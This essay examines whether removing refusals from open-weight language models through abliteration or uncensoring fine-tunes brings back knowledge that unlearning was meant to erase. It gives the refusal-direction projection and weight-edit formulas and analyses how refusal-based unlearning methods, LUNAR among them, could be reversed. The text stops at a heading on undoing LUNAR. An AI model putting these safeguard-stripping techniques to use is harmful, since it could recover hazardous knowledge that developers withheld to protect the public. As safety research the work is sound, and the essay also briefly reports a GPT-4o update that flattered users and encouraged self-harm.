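# How uncensoring open-weight language models can undo unlearning

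## Why might removing a model's refusals affect what it has unlearned?

Anyone can download, run and change the parameters of an open-weight language model. Developers train most of these models to decline certain requests, and some also try to make a model forget a whole area of knowledge, which is called unlearning. People who download the models often remove the refusals, for various reasons, and this may interfere with the unlearning. If a model only learned to decline questions about a subject instead of forgetting it, removing its refusals could bring that knowledge back, even if nobody intended to. Collateral reversal is the return of unlearned knowledge as a side effect of a change made for another purpose.

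### Weights, activations and refusals

A language model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. They stay fixed while people use the model. Activations are the numbers the model computes from its weights and the text it is processing, so they change with each new prompt. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the weights and therefore the activations that later prompts produce.

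A model's refusals usually come from safety training, a late stage in which developers teach it to decline requests they consider harmful. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that models acquire most of their core knowledge earlier, in pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from an enormous body of text, and that this knowledge is hard to remove. So when a model declines a request, it often still has the knowledge needed to answer.

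A company that runs a model on its own servers can also filter the model's inputs and outputs, and withdraw the model if it causes problems. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from the same company with over 3 million downloads a month. OpenAI cannot recall those copies, and anyone who has one can switch off an external filter. Open weights also let independent researchers study a model they could otherwise only query, which is one reason developers release them. But any lasting protection has to be in the weights and survive people editing them. Unlearning is appealing because nobody can extract knowledge that a model does not contain.

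### Removing knowledge and suppressing it

Unlearning starts from a forget set, which holds the material to be removed from the model, and a retain set, which holds material on which the model should stay as it was. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defends a strict definition in which the forget set is a precisely specified part of the training data and the retain set is all the rest. Exact unlearning means that the procedure yields the same probability distribution over models as training from scratch on the retain set alone. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, so two runs on the same data give slightly different models. Approximate unlearning lets the two distributions differ by up to a chosen tolerance.

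Exact unlearning is rarely feasible for a large language model, and much of the research called unlearning has a different aim. Some methods lower the probability of particular answers, some scramble the model's activations on a topic, and some train it to reply "I don't know". Yoon and colleagues prefer to call these suppression, obfuscation and refusal, respectively, and to reserve "unlearning" for the exact kind. But the broader usage has persisted, and it covers any change to a trained model after which it no longer has, or no longer shows, the chosen knowledge.

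An unlearning method that suppresses knowledge keeps it out of the model's output but leaves it in the weights, whereas one that removes knowledge leaves nothing to recover. Someone who can only chat with the model may be unable to tell which has happened, because in both cases the right answer fails to appear. Yoon and colleagues collect cases in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten material by rephrasing the question, putting it in another language, fine-tuning the model a little more, or even quantizing it, which means storing the weights at lower precision to save memory. Quantization adds no information, so it could not recover the material in a model that had never seen the forget set.

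Suppression may be good enough if the only worry is that users will extract private data or dangerous instructions, and the model reliably withholds them. Yoon and colleagues accept suppression where the aim is only to control outputs, but reject it where the forgetting has to survive later processing of the model. I think suppression is defensible for a hosted model, because the company controls every later change. It is much harder to defend for an open-weight model, because users make the later changes.

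### What the benchmarks measure

Experiments on unlearning keep returning to a few tests, and they measure different things.

WMDP is a multiple-choice benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cyber security. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, scored 73.2% on the biology questions before any unlearning. Successful unlearning should lower this score towards 25%. If a later change raises it again, the natural measure is the gap recovered, which is the share of the lost accuracy that comes back. For example, if unlearning lowers the score from 73.2% to 30% and a later edit raises it to 51.6%, the edit has recovered half the gap.

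The post's author scored the models by the probability they assigned to each of the four options. A model that would refuse to answer a question in conversation is still graded on the option it rates most likely, so its WMDP score and its conversations can give different impressions of what it has forgotten.

MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, serves as the control. Unlearning that lowers both MMLU and WMDP scores has damaged the model generally. If a later change raises both scores, the model may only have recovered from that general damage, so the rise in WMDP is weak evidence that specific knowledge has returned.

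TOFU and PISTOL test whether models forget invented facts. Because the facts are invented, the experimenters know exactly which training examples contained them and can train a second model without those examples. For each question, TOFU measures the probability that each model assigns to the correct answer relative to incorrect ones, then uses a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model's ratios resemble those of the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues criticize several later papers for using TOFU's questions without the retrained model and counting any failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting. A model that refuses every question scores very well by that measure, whereas a retrained model would guess, and some of its guesses would be partly right.

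### Who removes refusals, and how common it is

An uncensored variant is a copy of an open-weight model whose weights someone has changed so that it refuses less. People usually make one through abliteration or an uncensoring fine-tune. Abliteration finds the direction in the model's activations that separates prompts it refuses from prompts it answers, then edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along that direction. An uncensoring fine-tune trains the model to comply where it used to refuse. Jailbreaking, by contrast, relies on a cleverly worded prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

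*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) surveys such variants on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. It searched repository names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest the removal of safeguards, kept the models that generate text, and had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by 9 September 2025. Some search terms, such as "roleplay", were broad and may have included models whose refusals had not been changed, while the search will have missed variants with discreet names. The repositories had about 43.1 million recorded downloads in total, compared with 38.4 million at the time for a single popular model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These figures don't show how many people used the models, since one person may download the same file many times.

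The author then tested 20 of the modified models and 5 unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests, nearly all worded without jailbreaking tricks. GPT-5 graded the replies, and on a sample of 300, its grades for compliance matched the author's in 99.7% of cases. Unmodified models complied at least partially with 19.2% of the requests on average, and modified models with 80.0%.

The difference is large enough that the following caveats are unlikely to reverse its direction, but they do make its size less certain. The two groups are not the same models before and after modification, so part of the gap may reflect which models went into which group. One weakly aligned model, at 39%, raises the unmodified average; the other four average roughly 14%. Some of the requests also test Chinese content rules, and a reader elsewhere might see nothing unsafe in answering them. Most importantly, the survey measured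 compliance rather than knowledge, and a model can comply with a request while getting everything wrong.

Two other counts are higher. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counts 12,360 Hugging Face repositories tied to the removal of safeguards between January 2024 and early March 2026. Only 3,471 of these are original uncensored models; most of the rest are compressed copies that other people made to run on ordinary computers. A classifier had removed about three in ten of the initial search results as false positives, so any count from keywords alone warrants some caution. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts 11,598 models under a wider definition that includes models whose developers never added safeguards. The 10a Labs figure is a little under half a percent of the 2,669,509 public model repositories that *Learning From the Best* (2026) recorded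 on 28 February 2026. But production rose from about 89 original models a month to about 338 after an automated tool appeared in November 2025. A developer who releases a popular model should probably expect uncensored copies of it.

It is harder to establish why people want these models. The best evidence is indirect and comes from the software they build. Of 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on the code-sharing site GitHub, 37% were general chatbots, 16% were cybersecurity tools and another 16% processed documents. The rest included role-play and fiction. 10a Labs judged 25% of the applications explicitly malicious and the other 75% ambiguous, meaning that they could serve legitimate or harmful ends. For example, a legitimate user might be a security tester who needs to discuss attacks in order to defend against them, a novelist who wants convincing dialogue for a murderer, or someone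 outside China who wants a Chinese model to discuss politics freely. Safety researchers also remove refusals to find out how they work. All of these people may have no interest in what the developer made the model unlearn.

### Three conditions for collateral reversal

Take a harmless case. A developer trains a model on facts about Ilse Varnholt, a novelist who does not exist, among them that she was a clockmaker's daughter from Trieste. The developer then decides that the model should forget her, and trains it to reply "I don't know" to every question about her. Later a horror writer downloads the model, finds it squeamish, and removes its refusals. Someone asks the edited model where Varnholt came from. For "Trieste" to come back as a side effect of the horror writer's edit, three conditions have to hold together:

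1. The knowledge is still in the weights.
2. What blocks it is refusal, or something close to refusal.
3. The change that removes refusals also reaches prompts about the forget set.

If the unlearning had really erased Varnholt, the edited model might well stop replying "I don't know", but it could only guess at the town. One right answer may be luck, but a run of right answers about an invented person is much harder to explain that way. Past results suggest that knowledge often survives unlearning. Casper and colleagues report that a few dozen steps of adversarial fine-tuning have consistently been enough to undo state-of-the-art methods.

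Knowledge can survive unlearning without refusal being what blocks access to it. A method that scrambles the model's activations whenever Varnholt comes up makes the model produce garbled text, and an edit aimed at refusals may not undo the scrambling. The "I don't know" in the example is a borderline case. Like a refusal, it gives no answer, but the model may produce it through a different internal mechanism than "I can't help with that". *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* treats the idea that unlearning hides knowledge behind refusal as a hypothesis to test on each model, which seems right.

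There is some evidence that removing a model's refusals also changes its answers to prompts unlike those that prompted the edit. This matters here because the horror writer was thinking of gore, not a novelist's birthplace. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared original and abliterated models from two families on a decision task that contained nothing to refuse, and the original models never refused in 10,800 decisions. Abliteration still changed the answers. The models' optimism shifted in the same direction in both families, while the confidence they expressed rose in one and fell in the other. The edit could therefore change a model's answer about Varnholt, but the effect would depend on the model, and the new answer need not be correct.

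## What do abliteration and uncensoring fine-tunes change inside a model?

How far abliteration changes a model's answers about a forgotten subject depends partly on geometry, and the basic calculation is short.

### The refusal direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For each word or part of a word, it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. The list is a vector, so it has a direction, and one can measure how far it extends along any other direction, just as one can measure how far north someone has gone by walking north-east.

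Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends largely on one such direction. Across 13 chat models, adding the direction to the activations induced refusals and removing it suppressed them, according to Young's summary in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026). *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety training across languages, notes that adding the direction made models refuse even harmless requests. These interventions make the finding convincing. Harmful prompts might produce distinctive activations for many reasons, but if changing the activations changes the behavior, the behavior must depend on them.

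The direction is a difference between two averages. Take the mean activation on a set of harmful prompts, subtract the mean activation on a set of harmless ones, and scale the result to length one:

r = (mean on harmful − mean on harmless) / (length of that difference)

Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to each prompt and keeps what separates the two groups. But harmful prompts are not always the ones a model refuses, so *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) instead subtracts the mean over prompts that the model answered from the mean over prompts that it refused. The two methods should give similar results for an ordinary chat model. They could diverge after unlearning, because a model that has learned to reply "I don't know" about Ilse Varnholt declines a harmless question. Someone who removes refusals from a downloaded model will usually estimate r from general harmful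 requests, without forget-set prompts, so the estimate may miss anything specific to how the model declines to discuss her.

*Minionese* describes work by Zhao and colleagues (2025), who found one direction for whether a request is harmful and another for whether the model refuses it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the activations still marked the request as harmful. Subtracting the average activations for harmless prompts from those for harmful prompts may therefore mix the two signals, and the harmfulness signal has little to do with a question about a clockmaker's daughter.

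### What the projection removes

Abliteration removes the part of each activation that lies along r. For an activation x, the operation is

x' = x − r(r·x)

The product r·x is a number that tells how far x extends along r. Multiplying r by that number gives the part of x that lies along r. The formula subtracts that part and leaves the part perpendicular to r unchanged. In two dimensions, with r = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the result is (0, 4).

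A researcher can apply this formula while the model runs. Abliteration gets the same effect permanently by changing the weights. Suppose that a matrix W turns a layer's internal result z into the vector Wz, which the layer then adds to the residual stream. The edited matrix is

W' = (I − rrᵀ)W

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and rrᵀ picks out the part of a vector along r. Multiplying out gives W'z = Wz − r(r·Wz), which is the projection above applied to the layer's output. If the edit covers every matrix that writes to the residual stream, the model can no longer write anything along r. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the edit in this form, with the qualification that one direction mediates refusal only "to first order".

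The difference between the old matrix and the new one is r(rᵀW), in which every column is a multiple of r. The edit may change millions of numbers, but it changes each column only along r, which leaves a recognizable trace. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) compared 57 public abliterations with 37 harmless modifications, measuring how much of each weight change lay along its single strongest direction. A pure projection scores 1. On this measure alone, a randomly chosen abliteration scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless modification about 90% of the time. The measure can't establish that someone has removed refusals, because other narrow edits, including ones that strengthen refusals, leave a similar trace.

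The formula only subtracts, so it can't add knowledge the model lacks. Young cites an experiment in which projecting out a single vector raised a model's rate of unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while its score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

### How much of the unlearning would it remove?

Unlearning also changes a model's activations. The average change on forget-set prompts is the unlearning direction, which *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* uses as a second probe alongside the refusal direction. Collateral reversal may depend on how closely the two directions align.

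Suppose unlearning shifts the activations on Varnholt questions by a vector of length 10. The cosine c between this shift and r is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The projection removes a component of length 10c and, by Pythagoras' theorem, leaves a remainder of length 10√(1 − c²).

| Cosine with r | Component removed | Length left |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 4.4 |
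| 0.7 | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 9.5 |
| 0.012 (chance) | 0.12 | 10.0 |

The two lengths don't add up to 10 because the pieces are at right angles. For the same reason, the projection leaves most of the shift in place even when the overlap is fairly strong. The cosine has to reach about 0.87 before the projection halves the shift's length.

The bottom row shows the value expected by chance. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has an expected absolute cosine with r of about √(2/(4096π)), or 0.012, so two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. If an unlearning method's effect on the activations were unrelated to refusal, abliteration would leave it almost unchanged.

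The original model's activation on a Varnholt question probably had some component along r before unlearning, and the projection removes that too. Even if the unlearning shift lay entirely along r, the edited model would have the activation of an abliterated copy of the original model, not that of the original itself. Such a copy is therefore the fairer standard for judging how much the edit has restored.

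*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were closer to one another than to those for replies that cite a lack of ability or ask for a clearer request. "I don't know" looks more like a lack of ability than a policy refusal. On this evidence, a model that unlearned Varnholt by learning to reply "I can't help with that" should be more exposed to abliteration than one that learned to reply "I don't know".

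However, the same paper also found that adding any of the 11 directions to the activations produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that all the refusals share, while other features shape the style of each. "I don't know" might draw on that core and so be partly exposed after all. Results in *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* hint that unlearning doesn't simply increase a model's general tendency to refuse, because two of the unlearned models it tested, one of them trained on "I don't know" replies, refused less often than the original.

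### Limits of the calculation

The calculation describes one layer, but the model's output also depends on all the layers after it. These are nonlinear, so a remainder of 4.4 won't necessarily have 44% of the full shift's effect. It might block the answer completely or not at all. Later layers can also compensate for a missing component, which researchers call self-repair. Young lists self-repair as one possible reason some models keep refusing after the edit, but did not measure it.

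Some models also multiply each coordinate of a layer's output by a separate factor before adding the output to the residual stream. An output that was perpendicular to r may then regain a component along r. Young corrected for this in four models, and refusals fell by a further 3.1 to 19.9 percentage points. Average ability also fell in two of them, by 8.1 and 21.4 points.

Zero may not be a neutral value either. Activations on harmless prompts may normally have a nonzero component along r, and deleting it would then move them to values they would not normally take. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) makes this objection and reports that projection made one model produce nonsense. A model in that state could not produce sensible answers about Varnholt even if her whole biography were still in its weights, so its failure to answer would not be evidence that the unlearning had worked.

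Researchers disagree about how many directions refusal occupies. *Minionese* summarizes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal. Young cites other experiments in which a single direction was enough to steer refusal, and one in which a dominant direction had most of the effect while smaller ones, such as one for role-play, adjusted the result. These findings may be compatible, since a behavior can have several internal components and still respond to steering along one of them. But removing a component is different from steering along it, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* reports that some components of refusal remain after ablation.

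The edit's success varies widely. Young applied several versions of it to ten models and tested them on 972 harmful prompts. The unedited models refused between 56% and 90% of these, according to an automatic judge. After the simplest one-direction edit, with a cap on how far the model could depart from the original, they still refused between 21% and 90%. In one model the edit removed no refusals. Young also repeated the search for an edit on the two smallest models, in most runs deliberately changing only the random starting point, and the refusal rate moved by a median of 9.4 percentage points. So when an abliterated copy fails to bring back unlearned knowledge, the first thing to check is whether the edit removed the refusals.

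People have also begun to use edits that the formula above doesn't describe. Some remove several directions at once. Another kind adjusts each matrix, without using directions, so that its outputs on harmful prompts resemble its outputs on harmless ones. These edits can change parts of the activations that the simple projection leaves unchanged, so the cosine with a single r is a poor guide to how they would affect unlearning.

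The calculation treats unlearning as something added to an otherwise intact activation, so it fits some unlearning methods much better than others. It fits representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) less well, because RMU trains the model to move its activations on forget-set text towards a random vector. If RMU succeeded perfectly, every question about Varnholt would produce the same activation at some layer. Removing the component along r would change that activation, but it would still be identical for every question, so later layers could not use it to distinguish a question about her birthplace from one about her father's trade. Real RMU models do not make the activations identical, which leaves room for the partial recovery that researchers have measured in experiments.

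### Three ways a fine-tune can bring knowledge back

An uncensoring fine-tune has no formula of this kind, and nothing confines its changes to r. It could bring back knowledge by three routes:

1. The model unlearns its habit of refusing, and with it a refusal that was hiding the knowledge.
2. The weights drift in general, and the drift disturbs whatever was blocking the knowledge, refusal or not.
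3. The training examples contain material that overlaps the forget set, so the model learns it again.

Unlearning the refusal is the closest equivalent to abliteration, and it should mainly affect models whose unlearning works by making them refuse. Some evidence suggests that refusals are a small addition to a model and therefore easy to train away. Young cites two studies of safety training. In one, training on preferred replies left the ability to produce toxic text in place and taught the model to bypass it. In the other, safety fine-tuning changed the weights only minimally. Hurtado's results suggest that uncensoring by fine-tuning can also make a narrow change. In six fine-tunes of Qwen models where every weight could change, the change stayed concentrated along its strongest direction even as the models became uncensored.

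Drift has nothing specifically to do with refusals, and a fine-tune on cookery could cause it too. It therefore threatens more unlearning methods, including some that abliteration would barely affect. But it can also damage the knowledge itself. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) removed refusals from six models in two ways, by fine-tuning and by the projection described above. Neither was clearly better at removing refusals, as each did more on three of the models, but their side effects were very different. Fine-tuning reduced performance on general tasks by 13.4% on average, compared with 2.2% for the projection. Fine-tuning also raised the share of summaries with factual errors by 41.2 percentage points, while the projection lowered it by 1.7.

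Halloran used only one fine-tuning recipe, which other researchers had designed as an attack, so a gentler fine-tune might do less harm. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about a fine-tuned model's answers. If the horror writer fine-tuned a model this way and it stopped saying "I don't know" about Varnholt, it might well give a made-up birthplace.

Overlapping content is different because it would raise the model's score even if unlearning had erased everything. The knowledge would come from the new examples, not from the original weights. This is hardly a concern for Varnholt, an invented novelist whom nobody's fine-tuning data will mention. It is a serious concern for hazardous knowledge, because examples that teach a model to comply with dangerous requests may contain the kind of information the developer wanted to remove. One way to tell the difference is to give the same fine-tune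 to a model that never had the knowledge, since anything that model gains must come from the examples.

### How much community edits differ

Published edits vary far more than a single definition of abliteration suggests. Abliterlitics' *Gemma 4 E4B*, an analysis by the developer of a toolkit for inspecting edited weights, compared 23 modified copies of one small Google model with the original. The analysis is one person's work and has not been peer reviewed. The set also includes several full fine-tunes and a few copies whose makers were not trying to remove refusals. But the copies are easy to compare because they all started from the same model.

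The uncensored copies differed from the original model in 21 to 381 weight matrices, or about 3% to 53% of the total. On a school mathematics test, their scores ranged from 2 points above the original's to 27 below. On a broad knowledge test, they ranged from roughly level with the original's to 12 points below.

The analysis also measured KL divergence, which is zero when two models assign the same probabilities to every possible next word and grows as those probabilities move further apart. For the first word of replies to harmless prompts, it ranged from 0.001 to 1.10.

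The number of matrices an edit changes is a poor guide to its effect. Two edited copies of a model had changes in the same 381 matrices. One refused exactly as often as the original and kept its abilities. The other, whose changes were about 7.5 times as large, lost 21 points in mathematics and refused far less often.

Divergence is a better guide, but an imperfect one. The copies with the highest values were badly damaged, but two fine-tuned copies with values of only 0.05 and 0.07 lost 27 and 17 points in mathematics, and a copy with a value of 0.30 lost none. Young found something similar in a more controlled setting, where average ability changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points across 42 edited models. Divergence on the first word had almost no correlation with the change in ability, while divergence over whole replies had a moderate one. The first word of a reply is probably too little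 text to show what has happened to the rest.

Some of the apparent damage is also superficial. The copy with the largest loss in mathematics scored 60.4% when the grader required a particular answer format and 81.0% when it accepted any format. Strict grading could similarly distort a test of unlearning, by marking a recovered fact as absent because the edited model phrased it wrongly.

### Effects on prompts with nothing to refuse

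Tests of ability can miss changes in how a model answers. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* compared original and abliterated models on weekly forecasts of whether Polish shares would rise or fall. The abliterated models predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points in one model family and 7.4 in the other. They also used fewer words of uncertainty when they had to criticize their own forecasts, but this finding was exploratory and relied on a word list that the author finalized after the run. Loss of ability is unlikely to explain the added optimism, because one family became more optimistic even though it followed instructions equally well before and after the edit.

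One of the abliterated copies in the study came with an outdated prompt template, which garbled the instructions the model received. The author discarded that run and repeated it with the correct template. Anyone comparing a downloaded copy with its original needs to check for such mismatches, because a difference in the answers may come from the files distributed with the weights rather than the weights themselves.

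Courts need faithful translations and summaries of unpleasant material, which a model with safety training may tone down. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) found that abliteration reduced the share of sanitized summaries from 12.3% to 3.7%, while the quality of translations fell by less than 2% of the grading scale. Abliteration therefore reduced a milder form of withholding information than refusal, which is some reason to suspect that it could also affect models whose unlearning works by making them give generic answers.

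*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) inserted the activation pattern for a concept into a model and tested whether the model could report that something was there. Removing the refusal direction improved detection in all five models tested, with peak gains of 14.6 to 58.2 percentage points. Removing a random direction of matching size mostly gave no improvement, so the gains weren't the result of just any disturbance to the model. The refusal direction seems to be able to hold back some reports unrelated to harmful requests, although neither this study nor the previous two tested forgotten facts.

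## Which unlearning methods forget by refusing or deflecting?

What an uncensoring edit could undo depends largely on what the unlearning trained the model to do instead of answering. In *LUNAR*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on invented business contracts, used several methods to make it unlearn one of them, and asked each resulting version when that contract had taken effect. The correct answer was 06-02-1998. After gradient ascent the model gave a date in 2007, and after NPO it gave a date in 2019. After DPO it said it wasn't sure what the user was asking. After LUNAR, the paper's own method, it said it could not determine the contract's date, and named both companies. A model retrained without the contract gave a date in 2002.

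A test that only checks for the right date would pass all of these replies, but they probably have different causes. A wrong date involves no refusal, so removing refusals should have little effect on it. "I cannot determine" is a refusal, so an uncensoring edit might well change it. The reply after DPO falls between the two because it deflects the question without quite refusing to answer.

In the formulas below, x is a forget-set question, y is its correct answer, and π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to y during training. The original model, which stays fixed, assigns y the probability π₀(y|x).

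### Training a model to say "I don't know"

The simplest refusal-based method pairs each forget-set question with a reply such as "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Training maximizes the average of

log π(y_idk | x)

where y_idk is the "I don't know" reply. The correct answer appears nowhere in this objective. Its probability has to fall, because the probabilities of all possible replies sum to one, but it can stay ahead of every other answer. Suppose the model ends up assigning 90% to "I don't know", 6% to Trieste as Ilse Varnholt's birthplace, and 2% each to Genoa and Vienna. If an edit took away "I don't know" and left the rest in proportion, Trieste would have 60%. Real edits are messier than that, but the example shows how a model could decline nine times in ten and still know the answer.

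*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of fine-tuning as the first stage of a longer method and tested that stage separately. Its benchmark, RWKU, covers knowledge about real subjects such as Stephen King and scores replies by their overlap with the correct answer. After the first stage, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score fell from 70.3 to 43.0 on direct questions, but only from 85.6 to 77.1 on fill-in-the-blank sentences. This pattern would be expected if the model had learned to decline questions about King while keeping what it knew about him. However, the fine-tuning used about 6% of the forget-set text, and more data might have had a broader effect.

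DPO trains on a comparison between two replies. Researchers first used it to align models with human preferences. For unlearning, they make the refusal the preferred reply and the correct answer the rejected one. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, give the loss as the forget-set average of

−(2/β) log σ( β [ log(π(y_idk|x) / π(y|x)) − log(π₀(y_idk|x) / π₀(y|x)) ] )

The bracket measures how much more likely the refusal has become, relative to the correct answer, since training began. It starts at zero, and the loss falls as it grows. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how sharply the loss responds to changes in the bracket.

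DPO's loss depends only on how much training raises the probability of the refusal relative to the answer, so a model can lower it in different ways. Suppose the original model gives "Trieste" a probability of 80% and "I don't know" 1%. Training can make the refusal ten times more likely relative to the answer by raising the refusal to 10% and keeping Trieste at 80%, or by cutting Trieste to 8% and keeping the refusal at 1%. The loss is the same in both cases, but the first model has mainly learned to refuse and the second has mainly learned to avoid the answer. Two DPO models with equally good scores could therefore react differently to abliteration.

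A model that learns to say "I don't know" about one novelist may start saying it about others. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Yuan et al., 2025) addresses this with IDK-AP, which uses ordinary "I don't know" training on forget-set questions and adds a term called answer preservation on retain-set questions. The added term works like DPO with the preference reversed, lowering the probability of "I don't know" relative to the correct answer. This should make the refusals more selective, but it gives no reason to expect deeper forgetting, because the term doesn't apply to the forget set.

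### Rewarding a refusal boundary

RULE, which stands for reinforcement unlearning, treats forgetting as learning which questions to refuse. The model generates replies, a formula scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This training cannot start from an ordinary model, which almost never refuses a question about Stephen King and so would almost never be rewarded for refusing. The "I don't know" fine-tuning therefore comes first.

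The second stage adds a boundary set, which Zhang and colleagues made by having another model rewrite forget-set questions about someone else, for example J.K. Rowling in place of King. The questions look alike, but the model should refuse only the ones about King. The rewards are

- for a forget-set question: ½ if the reply matches a refusal pattern, plus ½ if it names the subject
- for a boundary question: ½ if the reply matches no refusal pattern, plus ½ if it overlaps enough with the original model's answer

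The overall forget-set score fell from 76.9 to 27.7 with one reinforcement learning algorithm and to 22.6 with another. Scores on fill-in-the-blank sentences, which the first stage had barely affected, fell to 28.0 and 20.2. Scores on neighboring knowledge that the model should have kept also fell, from 87.6 to 73.7 and 64.2.

Both stages matter. Without the initial fine-tuning, the forget-set score stayed at 71.4. Replacing the boundary set with unrelated material brought the forget-set score to 19.9, lower than the full method achieved with the same algorithm, but the score on neighboring knowledge fell to 23.6 because the model refused almost everything.

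None of RULE's rewards depends on whether the model could have answered. A model that refuses a question about King gets the same reward whether it remembers all his novels or none. The benchmark scores don't distinguish these cases either, because a refusal barely overlaps with the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues say they chose refusal as the learning signal instead of changes to internal representations. This choice makes RULE one of the purer cases of refusal-based unlearning.

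### Substitute answers

Training a model to give a different answer can also hide information that remains in it. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) trained a model to continue text about Harry Potter the way a model never trained on the books would.

They began by training a copy of the model further on the books, to exaggerate what it knew. Words whose scores rose in the copy were likely to be specific to Harry Potter. To estimate what a model without that knowledge would predict, they lowered the scores of those words:

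v_generic = v_original − α · max(0, v_copy − v_original)

Here v is the score a model gives each possible next word, and α controls the size of the correction. They also replaced distinctive names in the text with generic ones and recorded the original model's predictions for the altered text. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model to make these generic predictions on the real text.

Applied to Varnholt, the method would train the model to complete "a clockmaker's daughter from" with any plausible town. This is the clearest form of deflection, because the reply is fluent and contains no refusal. Abliteration would have no obvious way to restore "Trieste", even if the weights still linked it to Varnholt.

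### How LUNAR works

LUNAR moves the model's activations on forget-set questions to where they would be if the model were about to decline. The first step is to calculate an unlearning vector at a chosen layer:

u = (mean activation on reference prompts) − (mean activation on forget-set prompts)

The reference prompts are ones that the original model already declines. Adding u to the activation for a forget-set question therefore moves it from where such questions usually lie to where declined ones usually lie. Shen and colleagues then train the model to make this shift by itself. If a(x) is the original activation and a*(x) the new one, the loss is

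- on the forget set, the average length of a*(x) − (a(x) + u)
- on the retain set, the average length of a*(x) − a(x)

The loss is zero when every forget-set activation has moved by exactly u and no retain-set activation has moved. If training succeeds, the unlearning direction measured by comparing the new and old models at that layer should point along u.

Training changes one matrix, the down-projection, in one or a few chosen layers. It is the last step in the part of a layer that processes each word separately. Its output is a linear function of its input, so finding the best matrix is a least-squares problem with an exact solution. The researchers used gradient training instead because the exact calculation takes a lot of computation for large layers. They chose this matrix because earlier research suggests that models store facts in this part of a layer. All the other weights stay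 the same, so anything the other layers store about the contract is still there. LUNAR therefore probably meets the first condition for collateral reversal, that the knowledge is still in the weights.

Because the loss moves the activations for all forget-set questions by the same vector, it should also preserve the differences between them. In the ideal case, the model can still distinguish a question about Varnholt's birthplace from one about her father's trade, but it has become disposed to decline both.

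To choose the layer, the researchers compared the replies that each candidate layer produced, looking for ones that resembled phrases like "I don't have access to this information" and not refusals that mention danger or ethics. The wording of a LUNAR model's reply therefore doesn't reliably show where the researchers moved its activations. The reply may sound like ignorance even if they moved the activations towards those of harmful requests.

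### Harmful and unverifiable reference prompts

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of reference prompt. The first was harmful requests, which trigger the model's safety training. The second was 200 questions that GPT-4 wrote about imaginary things, such as countries, creatures and laws. The original models answered these questions by apologizing and saying they could not provide the information.

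Both kinds of prompts worked for removing common knowledge from pretraining, such as who wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. With either kind, ROUGE-1 (here, the share of the correct answer's words that also appear in the reply) fell to 0.000 on the forget set in all three models tested. The two versions' scores on retained facts were within 0.005 of each other. The harmful prompts worked better for removing knowledge gained through fine-tuning, because fine-tuned models had become less likely to admit ignorance and the method had less of that behavior to use.

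The choice should matter more for abliteration. Write the unlearning vector for harmful reference prompts as

u = (mean on harmful − mean on harmless) + (mean on harmless − mean on forget set)

The first bracket is the usual estimate of the refusal direction before scaling. The second reflects only how the forget set's subject differs from ordinary requests. If the second bracket is perpendicular to the first and half as long, the cosine between u and the refusal direction is about 0.89, and by the earlier overlap calculation, abliteration would remove most of the shift's length. If the brackets are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine is about 0.71, and abliteration would leave about 70% of the length.

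With unverifiable reference prompts, the calculation does not include the mean on harmful prompts. It uses only the difference between declining to describe an imaginary country and answering a question about a real contract. That difference probably overlaps less with the refusal direction, given the earlier evidence on replies that cite a lack of ability. Unverifiable prompts would therefore be the better choice for a developer who wants to limit the damage from abliteration. However, they seem to work less well on fine-tuned knowledge, which most experiments with invented facts use.

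The argument depends on the model treating forget-set questions as harmless. It does so for questions about contracts, novelists and *Romeo and Juliet*, but it may already treat questions about dangerous biology much like harmful requests. The difference between the two averages would then be small and might point in almost any direction. LUNAR's tests did not include a forget set on a dangerous topic like this.

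### Undoing LUNAR by subtracting its vector

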